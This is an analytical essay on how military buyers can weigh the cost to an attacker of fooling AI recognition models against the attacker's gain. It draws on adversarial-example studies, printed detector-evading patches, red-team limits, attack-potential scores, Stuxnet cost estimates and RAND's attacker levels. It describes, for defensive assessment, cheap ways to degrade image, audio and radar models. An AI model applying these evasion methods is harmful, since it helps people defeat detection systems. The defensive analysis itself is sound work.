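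The image test measured how much an attacker gains from having information about the model. It used a public collection of about 60,000 small pictures of everyday things such as dogs and ships, and a simple neural network that classified 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The attacker could alter every pixel. An attacker without access to the model designed the alterations using a substitute model.

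| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

The attack spoiled about 89% of the pictures the model had been getting right when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and about 75% when the attacker had none, which is 85% as much damage. That gap of about 14 percentage points gives a rough ceiling on what an adversary would pay to steal a model. If the gap were the same for trucks, and hiding one truck were worth $2,000, theft would be worth up to $2.8 million to a state with 10,000 trucks and up to $280,000 to one with 1,000.

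The gap could easily be wider for a real military model. Zhang and colleagues suspected that their pictures were so uniform that any stand-in model would closely resemble the target, and they advised the US Department of Defense to repeat the test on the models it actually uses. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%. Secrecy may also raise the attack cost more than it lowers the success rate, since an attacker without the training data has to gather and label their own.

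The speaker-identification test compared a sophisticated attack with crude ones. Without an attack, the program identified the speaker in 82% of Mandarin voice clips. The sophisticated attack, which added inaudible static calculated with full knowledge of a target model, reduced accuracy to 70%. Ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate (the number of sound measurements per second) reduced it to 32%. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate, which listeners could not hear, did serious damage. Turning down the volume had the least effect, reducing accuracy to 75%.

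The comparison wasn't quite fair, because Zhang and colleagues tested the sophisticated attack on a program that identifies speakers, and it was built to fool programs that transcribe speech. An attack built for speaker identification might have done better. They mention one, FAKEBOB, which worked over the air in 70% to 100% of other researchers' laboratory trials without access to the model's internals. But it is hard to dispute that the sophisticated attack took more resources than lowering a sampling rate, which anyone with basic audio software can do. The sophisticated attack needed a copy of a model and about a minute of computing for each second of speech, and it stopped working when the researchers played it into a microphone and sent it by radio.

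The crude attacks are easier to notice, so they carry a greater risk of exposure. In a statistical plot of the altered clips, those with static, lower volume or a lower sampling rate formed separate groups, while those altered by the sophisticated attacks were much harder to tell from the originals. The defender could also train the program on several sampling rates.

In a similar radar test, Zhang and colleagues simulated placing a corner reflector, a cheap metal shape that shows up as a bright spot on radar, on top of each vehicle. With reflectors a foot wide, the model's score on a standard measure of finding and identifying vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the model brought the score back to 56. A cluster of bright spots might also prompt someone to send a camera.

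Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples designed to hide things posed less of a risk to the Department of Defense than academic research implied, partly because cheaper and more practical methods often existed. This reduces concern about adversarial examples but not about the models, because a cheap alternative lowers C in the break-even condition. For example, a speaker-identification program that fails when someone lowers the sampling rate costs almost nothing to break.

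In a field trial, a drone filmed a Jeep carrying printed patches. The patches had cut detection almost to zero on a computer, but they stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet. Printed patches have been more successful in later work. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car roof, and the detector's confidence that anything was there fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. Strips laid around the car had worked best on a computer, reducing confidence by 86% on average, but the roof patch held up better outdoors. A tester who tries attacks only on a computer may therefore estimate the cost of the wrong attack. Woo and Lee assumed full knowledge of the detector, and lower confidence does not always mean a missed car. But a print shop can produce a sheet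 of that size, so most of the cost of this attack is probably in getting the model and designing the patch.

### The case for cost-driven threat models

A *threat model* describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that it must also estimate costs for the attacker and the defender. They reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 27% did not mention cost in any form. Another 57% tried to measure it, but often left out people's time and expertise.

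Apruzzese and colleagues base part of their case on what real attackers do. A security company gave them access to the logs of a detector that examines web pages for phishing sites, which imitate a real company's page to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector couldn't classify 9,174 pages with confidence. The researchers went through half of these to find 100 that might have been adversarial examples, and saw mostly simple tricks. The criminals had blurred the logo (23 pages), cropped it (20), restyled the company's name (25) or left the name out (16). The researchers saw no sign that the criminals had used mathematical methods from the research literature, but admit they can't be certain.

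The sample contains only pages that confused the detector, so it would exclude any attack good enough to make the detector confident that the page was harmless. The logs are therefore good evidence that cheap tricks are common and partly work, but weak evidence that nobody uses expensive ones.

Many researchers measure the cost of an attack by counting queries, the number of times the attacker submits something to the model. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, and four teams succeeded with all ten. The winners used 320 queries, the third-place team 608 and the fourth-place team 9,982, so by that measure the winning attack cost the least. But query counts leave out the attackers' own time and effort. The winners were two people who finished on the last of the 42 days, while the third-place team was one person who finished on day 12. The fourth-place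 team seems to have automated its attack and may have put in very little effort.

To compare such attacks, a buyer has to put a price on both time and queries. Suppose a day's skilled work costs $500. If the winners had worked throughout, they would have spent 84 person-days, compared with 12 for the other method, or $36,000 more to save 288 queries. Their method would be cheaper only if a query cost more than $125. A query would almost certainly cost less than that on a public website, but it could cost far more on a battlefield, where it might mean driving a truck into view of an enemy drone. The 84 days is an upper limit on the winners' effort, because they deliberately waited to see how others did.

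Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating human effort from the time it takes to write the attack's code, which version-control records can show. In their approach, the defender then weighs the attacker's benefit against the attacker's cost to estimate how likely an attack is, and combines that likelihood with the damage an attack would do to estimate the risk. The defender pays for a countermeasure only if the risk justifies it.

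Apruzzese and colleagues also welcome research on defences against attackers who know little about the system. A reviewer of their paper objected that some of these defences work only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing, and that researchers should not rely on this. They replied that defences against attackers with full knowledge are better when available, but that a defence against a likely, less knowledgeable attacker is still useful. They also agree that researchers should keep testing against attackers who know everything. The objection is stronger for a military buyer, because a wartime enemy may capture the equipment and learn how the defence works. The cost of learning this therefore belongs in C as a separate item, so that the buyer can remove it once a drone goes missing.

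### What a red team's effort proves

A buyer can replace some of these guesses with measurements by hiring a red team and recording what it spends. Suppose the team spends $300,000 and gets a launcher past the model. An adversary with the same knowledge, skills and prices could do the same for $300,000 or less, so $300,000 is an upper limit on C. If the adversary's expected gain and budget both exceed that amount, the buyer should reject the model.

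If a red team spends $300,000 and fails to break the model, C may be higher than $300,000, or the team may have missed a method that costs $5,000. The failure doesn't set the lower limit on C that the break-even condition requires. A successful break that costs more than the adversary could gain or spend doesn't show that the model meets the condition either, because a cheaper one may exist. Red teaming alone can prove only that a model fails the condition.

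Failed attacks can make a detector look stronger than it is, as happened in a 2020 malware competition that Apruzzese and colleagues also describe. The best detector stopped 77% of the malicious programs that contestants sent it, but one team got all 50 of its programs past every detector by embedding each one in another program file. A buyer who had hired one of the other teams to test the best detector might have thought it fairly strong.

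An attack can also fail because testers made a mistake. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* reports that testers have often applied white-box attacks incorrectly, and calls for extra checks that the attack was working. Successful attacks can be unreliable evidence too. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the original researchers had picked their best examples. The cost of a published attack is therefore a doubtful upper limit on what an attacker would need to spend until somebody repeats it.

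More failures provide more evidence, but slowly. Suppose ten independent teams of similar skill each spend $300,000 and all fail. If the true chance of success for such a team were 26%, ten failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. The result also applies only to teams like those ten, not to an enemy with a better idea. The evaluation method of the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for testing the security of IT products, similarly limits what evaluators can conclude from a sample of evidence. A sample without errors gives an evaluator "some confidence" in the rest, while a sample with errors calls the whole set into question.

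The upper limit that a successful break sets on an attack's cost also depends on what the red team knew. Owners often give testers the model to save time, and the $300,000 is then an upper limit only for an adversary who already has the model. If stealing it would cost $5 million, the limit for other adversaries is $5.3 million, and a black-box attack might well be cheaper. *ARMOR* (2026), on detecting cars from above, therefore uses two kinds of test. In one, the attacker designs a roof patch without knowing about the defence, which is the most practical approach for a real attacker. In the other, the attacker designs it with the defence in mind, which is the hardest case for the defender. A buyer who records the effort behind both tests can set an upper limit for each kind of adversary.

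Red teams also spend money on attempts that fail. If a team makes three attempts at $100,000 each and only the last succeeds, the attack costs at most $300,000 for an adversary who has to search the same way, but at most $100,000 for one who learns which attempt worked.

A real lower limit on an attack's cost requires an argument that accounts for every route the attacker could take. If an enemy can't hide a truck from a camera without covering it, the price of the cheapest cover is a lower limit on the per-use cost, whatever the cover's pattern. That limit can be wrong if the argument misses a route that requires no cover, such as bribing the person who reads the drone's reports.

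### Scoring effort without money

Product certifiers have long had to compare attacks that nobody can price. Under the Common Criteria they use *attack potential*, which *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014) describes as the minimum effort an attack needs to succeed. An evaluator scores the attack on five factors and adds up the points. The carmakers' version of the scale, given in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), appears below with a score for developing the truck pattern. The general scale has the same maximum scores as the carmakers' version for the four factors that GlobalPlatform (2026) lists, which are all except equipment.

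| Factor | Points | Truck pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | six months: 17 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | moderate: 4 |
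| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | standard: 0 |
| Total | | 30 |

In this version, a total of 13 or less means high attack feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The truck pattern totals 30 points, so its feasibility is very low.

The score may fall over time. If someone publishes a recipe that lets a proficient engineer design the pattern within a month, elapsed time falls from 17 points to 4 and expertise from 6 to 3. The total drops to 14, which is medium. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* found that new knowledge could move a score by up to 16 points, which is more than the width of the high, medium or low band (14, 6 and 5 points). AI tools that reduce the skill or time an attack needs also lower its score, so each score should be recorded with its date, as should any measured cost.

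*SoK* (2024) used the method to rate attacks on the cameras of self-driving cars. It based the knowledge factor on whether each attack was white-box, black-box or something in between. It left out elapsed time, worth up to 19 of the 57 possible points, because the attacks depended on hardware in ways that distorted that factor.

A separate scale for smartcards matches the break-even formula more closely. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) scores the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another card with written instructions. These two scores correspond to the fixed cost and the per-use cost. Taking more than a month adds 5 points in the finding stage and 8 in the repeating stage, so a card scores higher if the attack is still slow to repeat. If finding the attack reveals a master key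 that all the cards share, repeating it adds no points. The method is in current use, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes its own version.

The smartcard rules also deal with several of the problems that arise with red teams:

- The evaluator scores how long the attack would take an attacker, which can differ from how long the test took. A laboratory rarely spends more than three months attacking a card, and it may claim that an attack needs more than four only if measurements support the claim.
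- If the testers used special samples that an outsider would struggle to get, the attack earns up to 9 extra points, depending on how closely the developer guards them.
- Once the certifiers decide that a type of attack is mature, the effort of inventing it no longer counts. A buyer could treat a fixed cost that some enemy has already paid in the same way.
- An attack that takes too long to be useful counts as impractical. If a bank blocks a lost card within days, a method that takes a week to extract its keys is no threat.

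A certificate still doesn't provide the missing lower limit. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) does not require evaluators to test for weaknesses that need more than the assumed attack potential. In an example from FMV, Sweden's defence procurement agency, evaluators who assume attackers of "Basic" potential do not consider attacks that need "Moderate" potential or more. Passing means competent people looked for attacks up to a stated level and found none that worked.

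A buyer can use points for only half of the break-even condition. Under the Common Criteria, the developer states the attack potential of the expected attackers, and the evaluator checks whether the product resists it. This resembles comparing C with the attacker's budget, since both are in points. The expected gain has no such scale, so the buyer cannot tell from a score of 30 whether hiding the trucks is worth the effort. The points for time also don't reflect how long a patient state might keep working, because seven months of work and seven years both score 19.

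## Estimating what the attacker gains

Most of an attack's cost goes on things with a market price, such as engineers, computing and netting, but the gains in a war rarely have a market price. An enemy who gets a missile launcher past a drone may save the launcher and its crew, delay the other side's reaction by a day, or achieve a surprise that wins a battle. The same launcher can also be worth far more the night before an offensive than a week after it.

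The buyer has to value the gain as the adversary would. If a launcher that the drone missed destroys an $80 million aircraft, the buyer loses $80 million, and that figure matters when deciding how much to spend on protection. But the adversary decides whether to attack the model based on what the loss of the aircraft is worth to them. That may be very little if they are about to sign a ceasefire, or much more than $80 million if they need a victory to keep an ally in the war.

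An adversary's past choices give some evidence. An army that spent $50 million on decoys to protect its launchers presumably expected to gain at least that much. This is only a lower limit, though, and the break-even condition requires an upper one. Options the adversary rejected are more useful because they can provide an upper limit. If the same army could have afforded $200 million for bunkers that would have protected the launchers completely, but decided against them, it probably valued that protection at less than $200 million.

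### From one error to a sum of money

The estimate starts with how a single model error affects the mission. Suppose that when the model misses a launcher, the artillery doesn't fire at it after that flight. If the enemy values a launcher and its crew at $4 million, and the artillery destroys one in four launchers the drones report, each miss is worth $1 million to the enemy. This is g, the gain from one success.

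The buyer then allows for everything else that might catch the error. Say the model misses 10% of ordinary launchers and 70% of disguised ones, so the disguise accounts for 60 percentage points. An analyst watching the video spots half of the launchers that the model missed, and a radar aircraft finds a third of the rest. The chance that the disguise works is

p = 0.6 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.2

These fractions depend on how the army works. If the analyst looks only at vehicles the model has marked, they will never notice one it missed, so the factor of one half disappears and p doubles to 0.4. Multiplying the fractions also assumes that the checks fail independently. A disguise that hides the launcher from the model may also hide it from the analyst, in which case p is higher than the calculated value.

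The expected gain also depends on n, the number of times the attacker can use the flaw before the army fixes it. If drones pass over disguised launchers five times a day, and the army takes 30 days to notice the problem and retrain the model, n is 150. The expected gain is 150 × 0.2 × $1 million, or $30 million.

The last step is to subtract what the adversary could gain by its next-best method. Ordinary netting doesn't count here, because it is another way of making the drone miss the launcher and is already among the routes in C. But the enemy could move its launchers every night instead. If that would save $18 million worth of launchers over the same month and cost $3 million in fuel and wear, the enemy can have $15 million without fooling the model at all. Let A be the gain from the next-best method minus its cost. The attack is worth making only if

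C ≤ V − A

Here V − A is $15 million, half of the original estimate. A is never less than zero, because the enemy can always do nothing. The subtraction assumes that the enemy has to choose between disguising its launchers and moving them. If it can do both, the buyer should subtract only the value of the launchers that moving would have saved anyway.

### What Stuxnet cost and what it was worth

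The best-studied estimate of what an attack was worth to a state comes from a case of computer sabotage that involved no AI model. The United States and Israel built Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), to damage the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Researchers discovered it in 2010. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the worm travelled on removable drives. On computers without the particular Siemens control equipment it targeted, it only copied itself.

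In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) estimated the costs and benefits for both sides of the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme. She defines the balance between two adversaries as the value minus the cost of attacking, compared with the value minus the cost of defending. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she summarises her estimates: the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and Iran probably spent only tens of millions on defence. But both sides seem to have valued the programme at around $10 billion a year. She cites the revenue that the United States gave up to undermine the programme, and that Iran gave up to keep it, as evidence of their resolve.

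The attack was expensive mainly because of the intelligence it needed. In the policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Slayton explains that the attackers had to know how the plant's engineers ran the centrifuges, including the settings that controlled the pressure inside them. Engineers pass on much of this knowledge without writing it down, so the attackers needed human spies. Skilled labour cost both sides more than technology did.

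On these figures, costs hardly affect the result. If the attack cost $300 million and the defence $30 million, value minus cost for one year is $9.7 billion for the attackers and $9.97 billion for Iran. The two results differ by less than 3%, even though the attack cost ten times as much as the defence. Slayton concludes that the perceived benefits were probably about a hundred times greater than the perceived costs, and that leaders were therefore unlikely to have focused on costs.

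However, $10 billion a year is the value of the whole programme, and Stuxnet only delayed it. Slayton puts the delay at less than three months. At that rate, the delay is worth at most $2.5 billion, or about eight times a cost of $300 million.

Other writers give very different figures for both the cost and the delay. Smythe's *Cult of the Cyber Offensive* puts the cost at $300 million over six years and the delay at one to two years. The worm shut down 984 centrifuges, about 30% of Iran's capacity, but Iran seems to have made up the lost production by overworking the rest. Ralph Langner, a German researcher who analysed the worm's code, estimated that it cost around $10 million to develop and caused a delay of about two years. Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* (2024) repeats a Dutch newspaper's much higher cost figure of $1 billion, which Cluley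 doubts in *Stuxnet*.

The gain is 2.5 times the cost if we assume the highest cost and the shortest delay, and 2,000 times the cost if we assume the lowest cost and a two-year delay. V depends on the delay the attackers expected beforehand, and they presumably hoped for more than three months.

### Valeriano's criticism and Slayton's reply

Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, welcomed Slayton's argument that serious cyberattacks are difficult and expensive, but criticised her choice of Stuxnet as a case because he thought such an enormous operation against an isolated plant was probably an outlier. He also doubted that the balance between offence and defence was a sound basis for her article, partly because it is hard to say which weapons are offensive. Finally, he asked what leaders were focused on, if not costs.

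Slayton replied that people study the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl because those events were influential, even though they weren't typical, and that Stuxnet had used computers to cause physical damage, which many states want to do. She said she had avoided the problem of classifying weapons by comparing the two sides' skills and the complexity of their goals. She also pointed out that Valeriano's quotation left out the part of her sentence that explained what leaders focused on, which was the value they attached to the nuclear programme.

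Slayton is right about the quotation, and her defence of the case is sound, but one influential case can show only that a state sometimes expects to gain far more than an attack costs, not how often this happens. She also argues that the balance makes sense only for specific operations between specific adversaries, so a buyer shouldn't apply the Stuxnet ratio to an enemy hiding trucks.

They also disagreed about whether anyone can estimate the chance that an attack will succeed. Valeriano thought that public records of breaches and the many military wargames could supply the data. Slayton answered that many breaches never become public and that intruders rarely describe their false starts, which are part of the cost. In 2015 she asked an organiser of the US National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a successful intrusion took. The organisers didn't collect that figure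 because recording each attempt would have distracted the participants. The organiser also thought the exercise was too artificial to provide good data. A buyer who pays for an exercise can require a log of attempts, but this doesn't make the exercise more realistic.

### Why Malone found the opposite ratio

In *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Malone (2012) estimated that the defender spent $7.30 on Stuxnet for every dollar the attackers spent.

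Malone assumed that the attackers were a team of ten working for four years at the average advertised US government salary for information security. Their salaries came to $3.5 million. Computing infrastructure added $242,000 and a centrifuge for testing added $20,000. Malone then added 25% for secrecy, a figure from a memoir about secret aircraft projects at Lockheed. The total was $4.7 million.

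Iran's spending on defence was harder to find. Malone averaged three estimates of the country's annual nuclear budget:

- $224 million, by scaling down the budget of the US nuclear security agency to the size of Iran's economy;
- $826 million, by assuming that Iran spent 9% of its military budget on nuclear work, as nuclear-armed states do on average;
- $270 million, from a remark in a speech by Iran's president.

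The average for Iran was $440 million. The US agency spent 7.8% of its budget on protecting its nuclear sites and materials, and applying that share to Iran's average gave $34.3 million.

| | Malone | Slayton |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' cost | $4.7 million | hundreds of millions |
| Defender's cost | $34.3 million | tens of millions |
| Defender's dollars per attacker's dollar | 7.3 | roughly 0.1 |

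Malone and Slayton roughly agree on the cost of the defence. Their ratios favour opposite sides because their estimates of the attackers' cost differ by a factor of at least 20. Malone counted the cost of the programmers, their computers and one centrifuge. His thesis mentions extensive reconnaissance but includes no money for it, while Slayton considers intelligence the main expense.

Malone may also have underestimated how much programming Stuxnet required. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) describes a later analysis in which Langner found two separate attack routines. The famous one changed the speed of the centrifuges, but an earlier one was about ten times as complex and stealthy.

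The ratio also depends heavily on what Malone's defence figure counts. That figure covers one year, while the attackers' figure covers four, and it includes guards and fences as well as computer security. Counting four years of defence raises the ratio from 7.3 to 29. Counting four years of information security alone, at the share Malone gives for the US agency, lowers it to just under 1.

A similar problem affects Malone's other case, the flood of internet traffic that disabled Estonian websites in 2007. Malone calculated that the defenders spent $424 for every dollar of attack by dividing an estimate of the entire computer-security budgets of the government and several companies by $72,000 for rented attack computers. But those budgets pay for protection against every kind of attack all year round. Neither case gives a strict cost-exchange ratio either, because the defenders' spending didn't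 cancel the attack.

According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), scholars lean towards the view that attackers have the general advantage over defenders, but they have reached no consensus. The break-even condition doesn't depend on which side has the advantage. Whether Stuxnet cost $4.7 million or $300 million, the attackers could reasonably have expected it to be worth more than that.

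### What can still deter a state

If a state would gain a hundred times what an attack costs, comparing the two will rarely rule out the attack. The state might still decide not to attack because the attempt would probably fail, the consequences of discovery would be too severe, or it has a better alternative.

When the possible gain is much larger than the cost, an attack is worth attempting unless it is almost certain to fail. An attack that costs $100 million and could gain $10 billion breaks even at a success rate of 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, a red team would have to make about 300 independent attempts and fail every time.

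If the same attack works half the time, it brings in $5 billion on average, so discovery would have to cost the attackers another $4.9 billion before the attack stopped being worthwhile. Stuxnet's discovery had consequences, but it is hard to say whether they cost the attackers billions. According to the Cato Institute, the worm infected more than 100,000 computers worldwide and provoked Iran into attacking American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The Washington Institute places those attacks after new sanctions as well as after the discovery, so Stuxnet may not have been the only cause. Slayton adds that the attack probably made Iran more determined to enrich uranium, which would have reduced what the attackers gained.

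A good alternative changes the result much more. Langner compared Stuxnet with an air strike and estimated that the strike would have cost several times as much in equipment alone. An Israeli official had expected such a strike to delay Iran by two or three years. In Federal News Network's *Stuxnet holds appeal as alternative weapon of war* (2011), Langner compared Stuxnet with a conventional war that would have cost billions of dollars and killed thousands of people to cause the same two-year delay.

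If both methods produce the same delay, its value appears in both V and A and cancels out. Writing C′ for the cost of the alternative, the condition C ≤ V − A becomes

C ≤ C′

The attackers should then pay for the worm only if it costs less than the air strike, however much they value the delay. The cost of the strike, C′, has to include the lives lost and the risk of a wider war, but it is probably easier to estimate than the value of stopping a nuclear programme. C′ was enormous, so Stuxnet looked cheap by comparison. Slayton notes that the United States wanted to prevent an Israeli strike on Natanz.

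On a battlefield, the enemy may have a much cheaper alternative to attacking the model. If it can destroy reconnaissance drones on their airfield for $5 million, it has no reason to spend $20 million on fooling the drones' recognition model, even if the battle is worth $5 billion. The buyer could accept the model as it is and spend the money on protecting the airfield. But once the airfield is well protected, the enemy no longer has that alternative and may start working on an attack on the model.

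The historical record is a weak test of whether something other than cost keeps states from attacking. Smythe cites a count of 272 cyber operations between opposing states from 2000 to 2016, of which only 40 seriously damaged or sabotaged networks or systems. If states carried out every attack whose expected gain exceeded its cost, one might expect more sabotage. But the count covers only recorded operations, and nobody knows how many worthwhile targets states passed over.

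The profit test is still useful for routine concealment. In the earlier example, a state paid $700 to disguise each of its 10,000 trucks and gained an average of $1,200 per truck, so a modest improvement in the model could make the attack unprofitable.

### Adversarial risk analysis

The buyer will rarely know V well enough to give a single figure. *Adversarial risk analysis*, which David Ríos Insua and others developed, uses a probability distribution instead. Ordinary game theory usually assumes that each side knows what the other wants and believes. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, call this unrealistic in security, where adversaries conceal such things. They also think game theory tends to recommend expensive defences because it assumes that the opponent will do the most damage possible.

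In their method, the defender works through the attacker's decision but treats the attacker's values and beliefs as uncertain:

1. Write down how the attacker would decide, for example by attacking whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost.
2. Pick a value at random for each unknown, from the range the defender considers plausible.
3. Work out what an attacker with those values would do.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of trials in which the attacker attacks is the estimated probability of an attack.
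5. Choose the defence with the best average result for the defender.

Suppose an attack costs $2.5 million and the enemy has no worthwhile alternative. The buyer's analysts think a successful attack could be worth $1 million, $5 million or $20 million to the enemy, and that the enemy might put its chance of success at either 20% or 60%. The analysts consider all six combinations equally likely.

| Value of a success | Expected gain at 20% | Expected gain at 60% |
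|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.6 million |
| $5 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| $20 million | $4 million | $12 million |

The expected gain exceeds the cost in three of the six cases, so the probability of an attack is 50%. If a better model halves the enemy's chances, every figure in the table halves. Only the $12 million gain, now $6 million, still exceeds the cost, so the probability of an attack falls to about 17%.

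A buyer who used only the averages would have multiplied a value of $8.7 million by a success rate of 40%, for an expected gain of $3.5 million, and concluded that the enemy would certainly attack. With the better model, the expected gain would be $1.7 million, and the buyer would rule out an attack, even though the distribution still gives a one in six chance of one.

The buyer's own loss is used only in the last step. Suppose a successful attack would cost the buyer $30 million, and the buyer's testers put the chance of success at 40% against the old model and 20% against the new one. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × $30 million, or $6 million, with the old model and $1 million with the new one, so the new model is worth up to $5 million more than the old.

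Banks and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. A defender who disguises a launcher doesn't know, first, whether the disguise will work on the day; second, what the enemy wants, believes and can afford; and third, how the enemy makes decisions. The enemy might calculate carefully, copy what it did last time, or choose more or less at random, and the defender can assign a probability to each of these possibilities.

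Researchers have applied adversarial risk analysis to choosing routes where an enemy may lie in ambush, protecting ships from pirates and defending against drones. *Adversarial Graph Traversal (2026)* simulates a convoy crossing a city during an insurgency and reports that the convoy does better when its planner uses the method. The simulation is simplified, however, and assumes the insurgents know the costs and payoffs perfectly. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020), Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues train a classifier on simulated attacks from an adversary whose aims they don't know precisely. Kireev and colleagues found that training against the wrong kind of attacker can give little protection, so this approach could help a buyer who doesn't want to rely on one guess about the attacker.

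The probabilities are still the buyer's opinions. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) notes that the defender has to assume a form for the attacker's utility function, the rule that scores each outcome by how much the attacker wants it. Removing the $20 million row from the example would cut the estimated probability of an attack from 50% to 25% for the old model and from 17% to zero for the new one. The buyer should ask who chose the range and whether they wanted the model to pass.

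An average over possible attackers can also hide the most dangerous one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* gives each type of attacker a probability and finds that the worst losses depend on the type that wants to do harm, rather than the type that weighs cost against reward. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the enemy in the example wants to do harm and will attack at any price it can afford. The probability of an attack with the better model then rises from 17% to 25%, and making the attack less profitable cannot bring it below 10%.

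## Comparing state and non-state attackers

Even an adversary willing to spend any amount to do harm is limited by its budget. Budgets vary much more between adversaries than expected gains do, so choosing which adversaries to guard against can affect the result more than any measurement of the model.

Suppose a buyer considers three adversaries for the same recognition model.

| Adversary | Expected gain | Budget | Attack cost must exceed |
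|---|---|---|---|
| Small armed group | $5 million | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Funded militia | $5 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| State | $20 million | $1 billion | $20 million |

The last column shows the smaller of each adversary's gain and budget. If the buyer considers all three adversaries, breaking the model has to cost more than $20 million. If the buyer leaves out the state, the requirement falls to $1 million, and if the buyer also leaves out the militia, it falls to $50,000. A model that costs $3 million to break therefore passes only if the buyer leaves out the state.

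The buyer also needs different information about each adversary. Doubling what the militia could gain would not change the requirement, because the militia has only $1 million to spend. The requirement for the state would be the same whether its budget were $100 million or $1 billion, but would double if its gain doubled. It therefore makes sense to investigate the finances of the two groups and the aims of the state.

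### RAND's five levels

A buyer who doesn't know an adversary's budget can start from a published scale. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers how AI companies can protect their models' weights from thieves. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who has them can run the model without restrictions. The report defines five levels of "operational capacity" (OC), each with an upper limit on the resources behind a single operation.

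| Level | People | Time | Money | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one person with some security expertise | several days | $1,000 | hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | one capable professional | several weeks | $10,000 | individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals | several months | $1 million | well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, insiders |
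| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | a year | $10 million | leading state-backed groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion | the most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

The steps between levels are large, so rounding matters. The small group's $50,000 falls between OC2 and OC3. If a buyer rounds up to OC3, the requirement for that group becomes 20 times as strict, and rounding down to OC2 cuts it to a fifth.

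The state's OC level is also hard to determine. The state could afford an OC5 operation, but it is unlikely to make an attack that gains $20 million a top priority. If it is treated as an OC4 attacker, its budget is $10 million, which is less than the gain, so the requirement falls from $20 million to $10 million.

But that $10 million may leave out some of the wages. At the earlier price of $500 for a day's skilled work, 100 people working 250 days would cost $12.5 million. If the $10 million is in addition to the staff, an OC4 operation has resources worth up to $22.5 million in total, and the requirement goes back to $20 million.

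RAND designed the scale for theft, and only part of it applies to attacks that make a model give wrong answers. Its figures for people, time and money describe the attacker, so a buyer can use them as budgets for any kind of attack. RAND's feasibility ratings for each attack are less useful. They cover 38 ways of stealing weights, mainly those of very large language models that companies run online. A recognition model on a drone is usually far smaller, and an enemy may get it by shooting the drone down. RAND also left out training-data poisoning and most prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, because a thief is less likely to need them.

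A thief also has to succeed only once, while a truck crew has to fool the model every time a drone passes. The crew therefore has a per-use cost as well as a fixed cost, and RAND's levels don't separate the two.

The ratings can still help with one part of the attack cost, the cost of stealing the model for a white-box attack. Only eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for the three lower levels but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The ratings assume an average technology company with basic security, so a careful defence contractor should be harder to steal from. They are also least certain for the strongest attackers, because the experts RAND consulted disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels.

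*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five levels and budgets to the techniques and know-how used to build AI systems. People remember this knowledge and can give it away in conversation. The experts in the study thought spying through human contacts was highly feasible at every level, even for an amateur with $1,000. An army that wants to keep the design of its recognition model secret has the same problem.

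### The Defense Science Board's tiers

An older scale ranks attackers by what they are able to do. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, published it in 2013 after studying how military computer systems would cope with attacks. It has six tiers:

- Attackers in tiers I and II use weaknesses that are already known. Those in tier I rely on other people's tools, while those in tier II can write their own.
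- Attackers in tiers III and IV discover new weaknesses. Tier IV attackers work in larger and better organised teams.
- Attackers in tiers V and VI create weaknesses, for instance by tampering with a product before delivery. Tier VI states can also use spies and the rest of their military and intelligence services, and can run many such operations at once.

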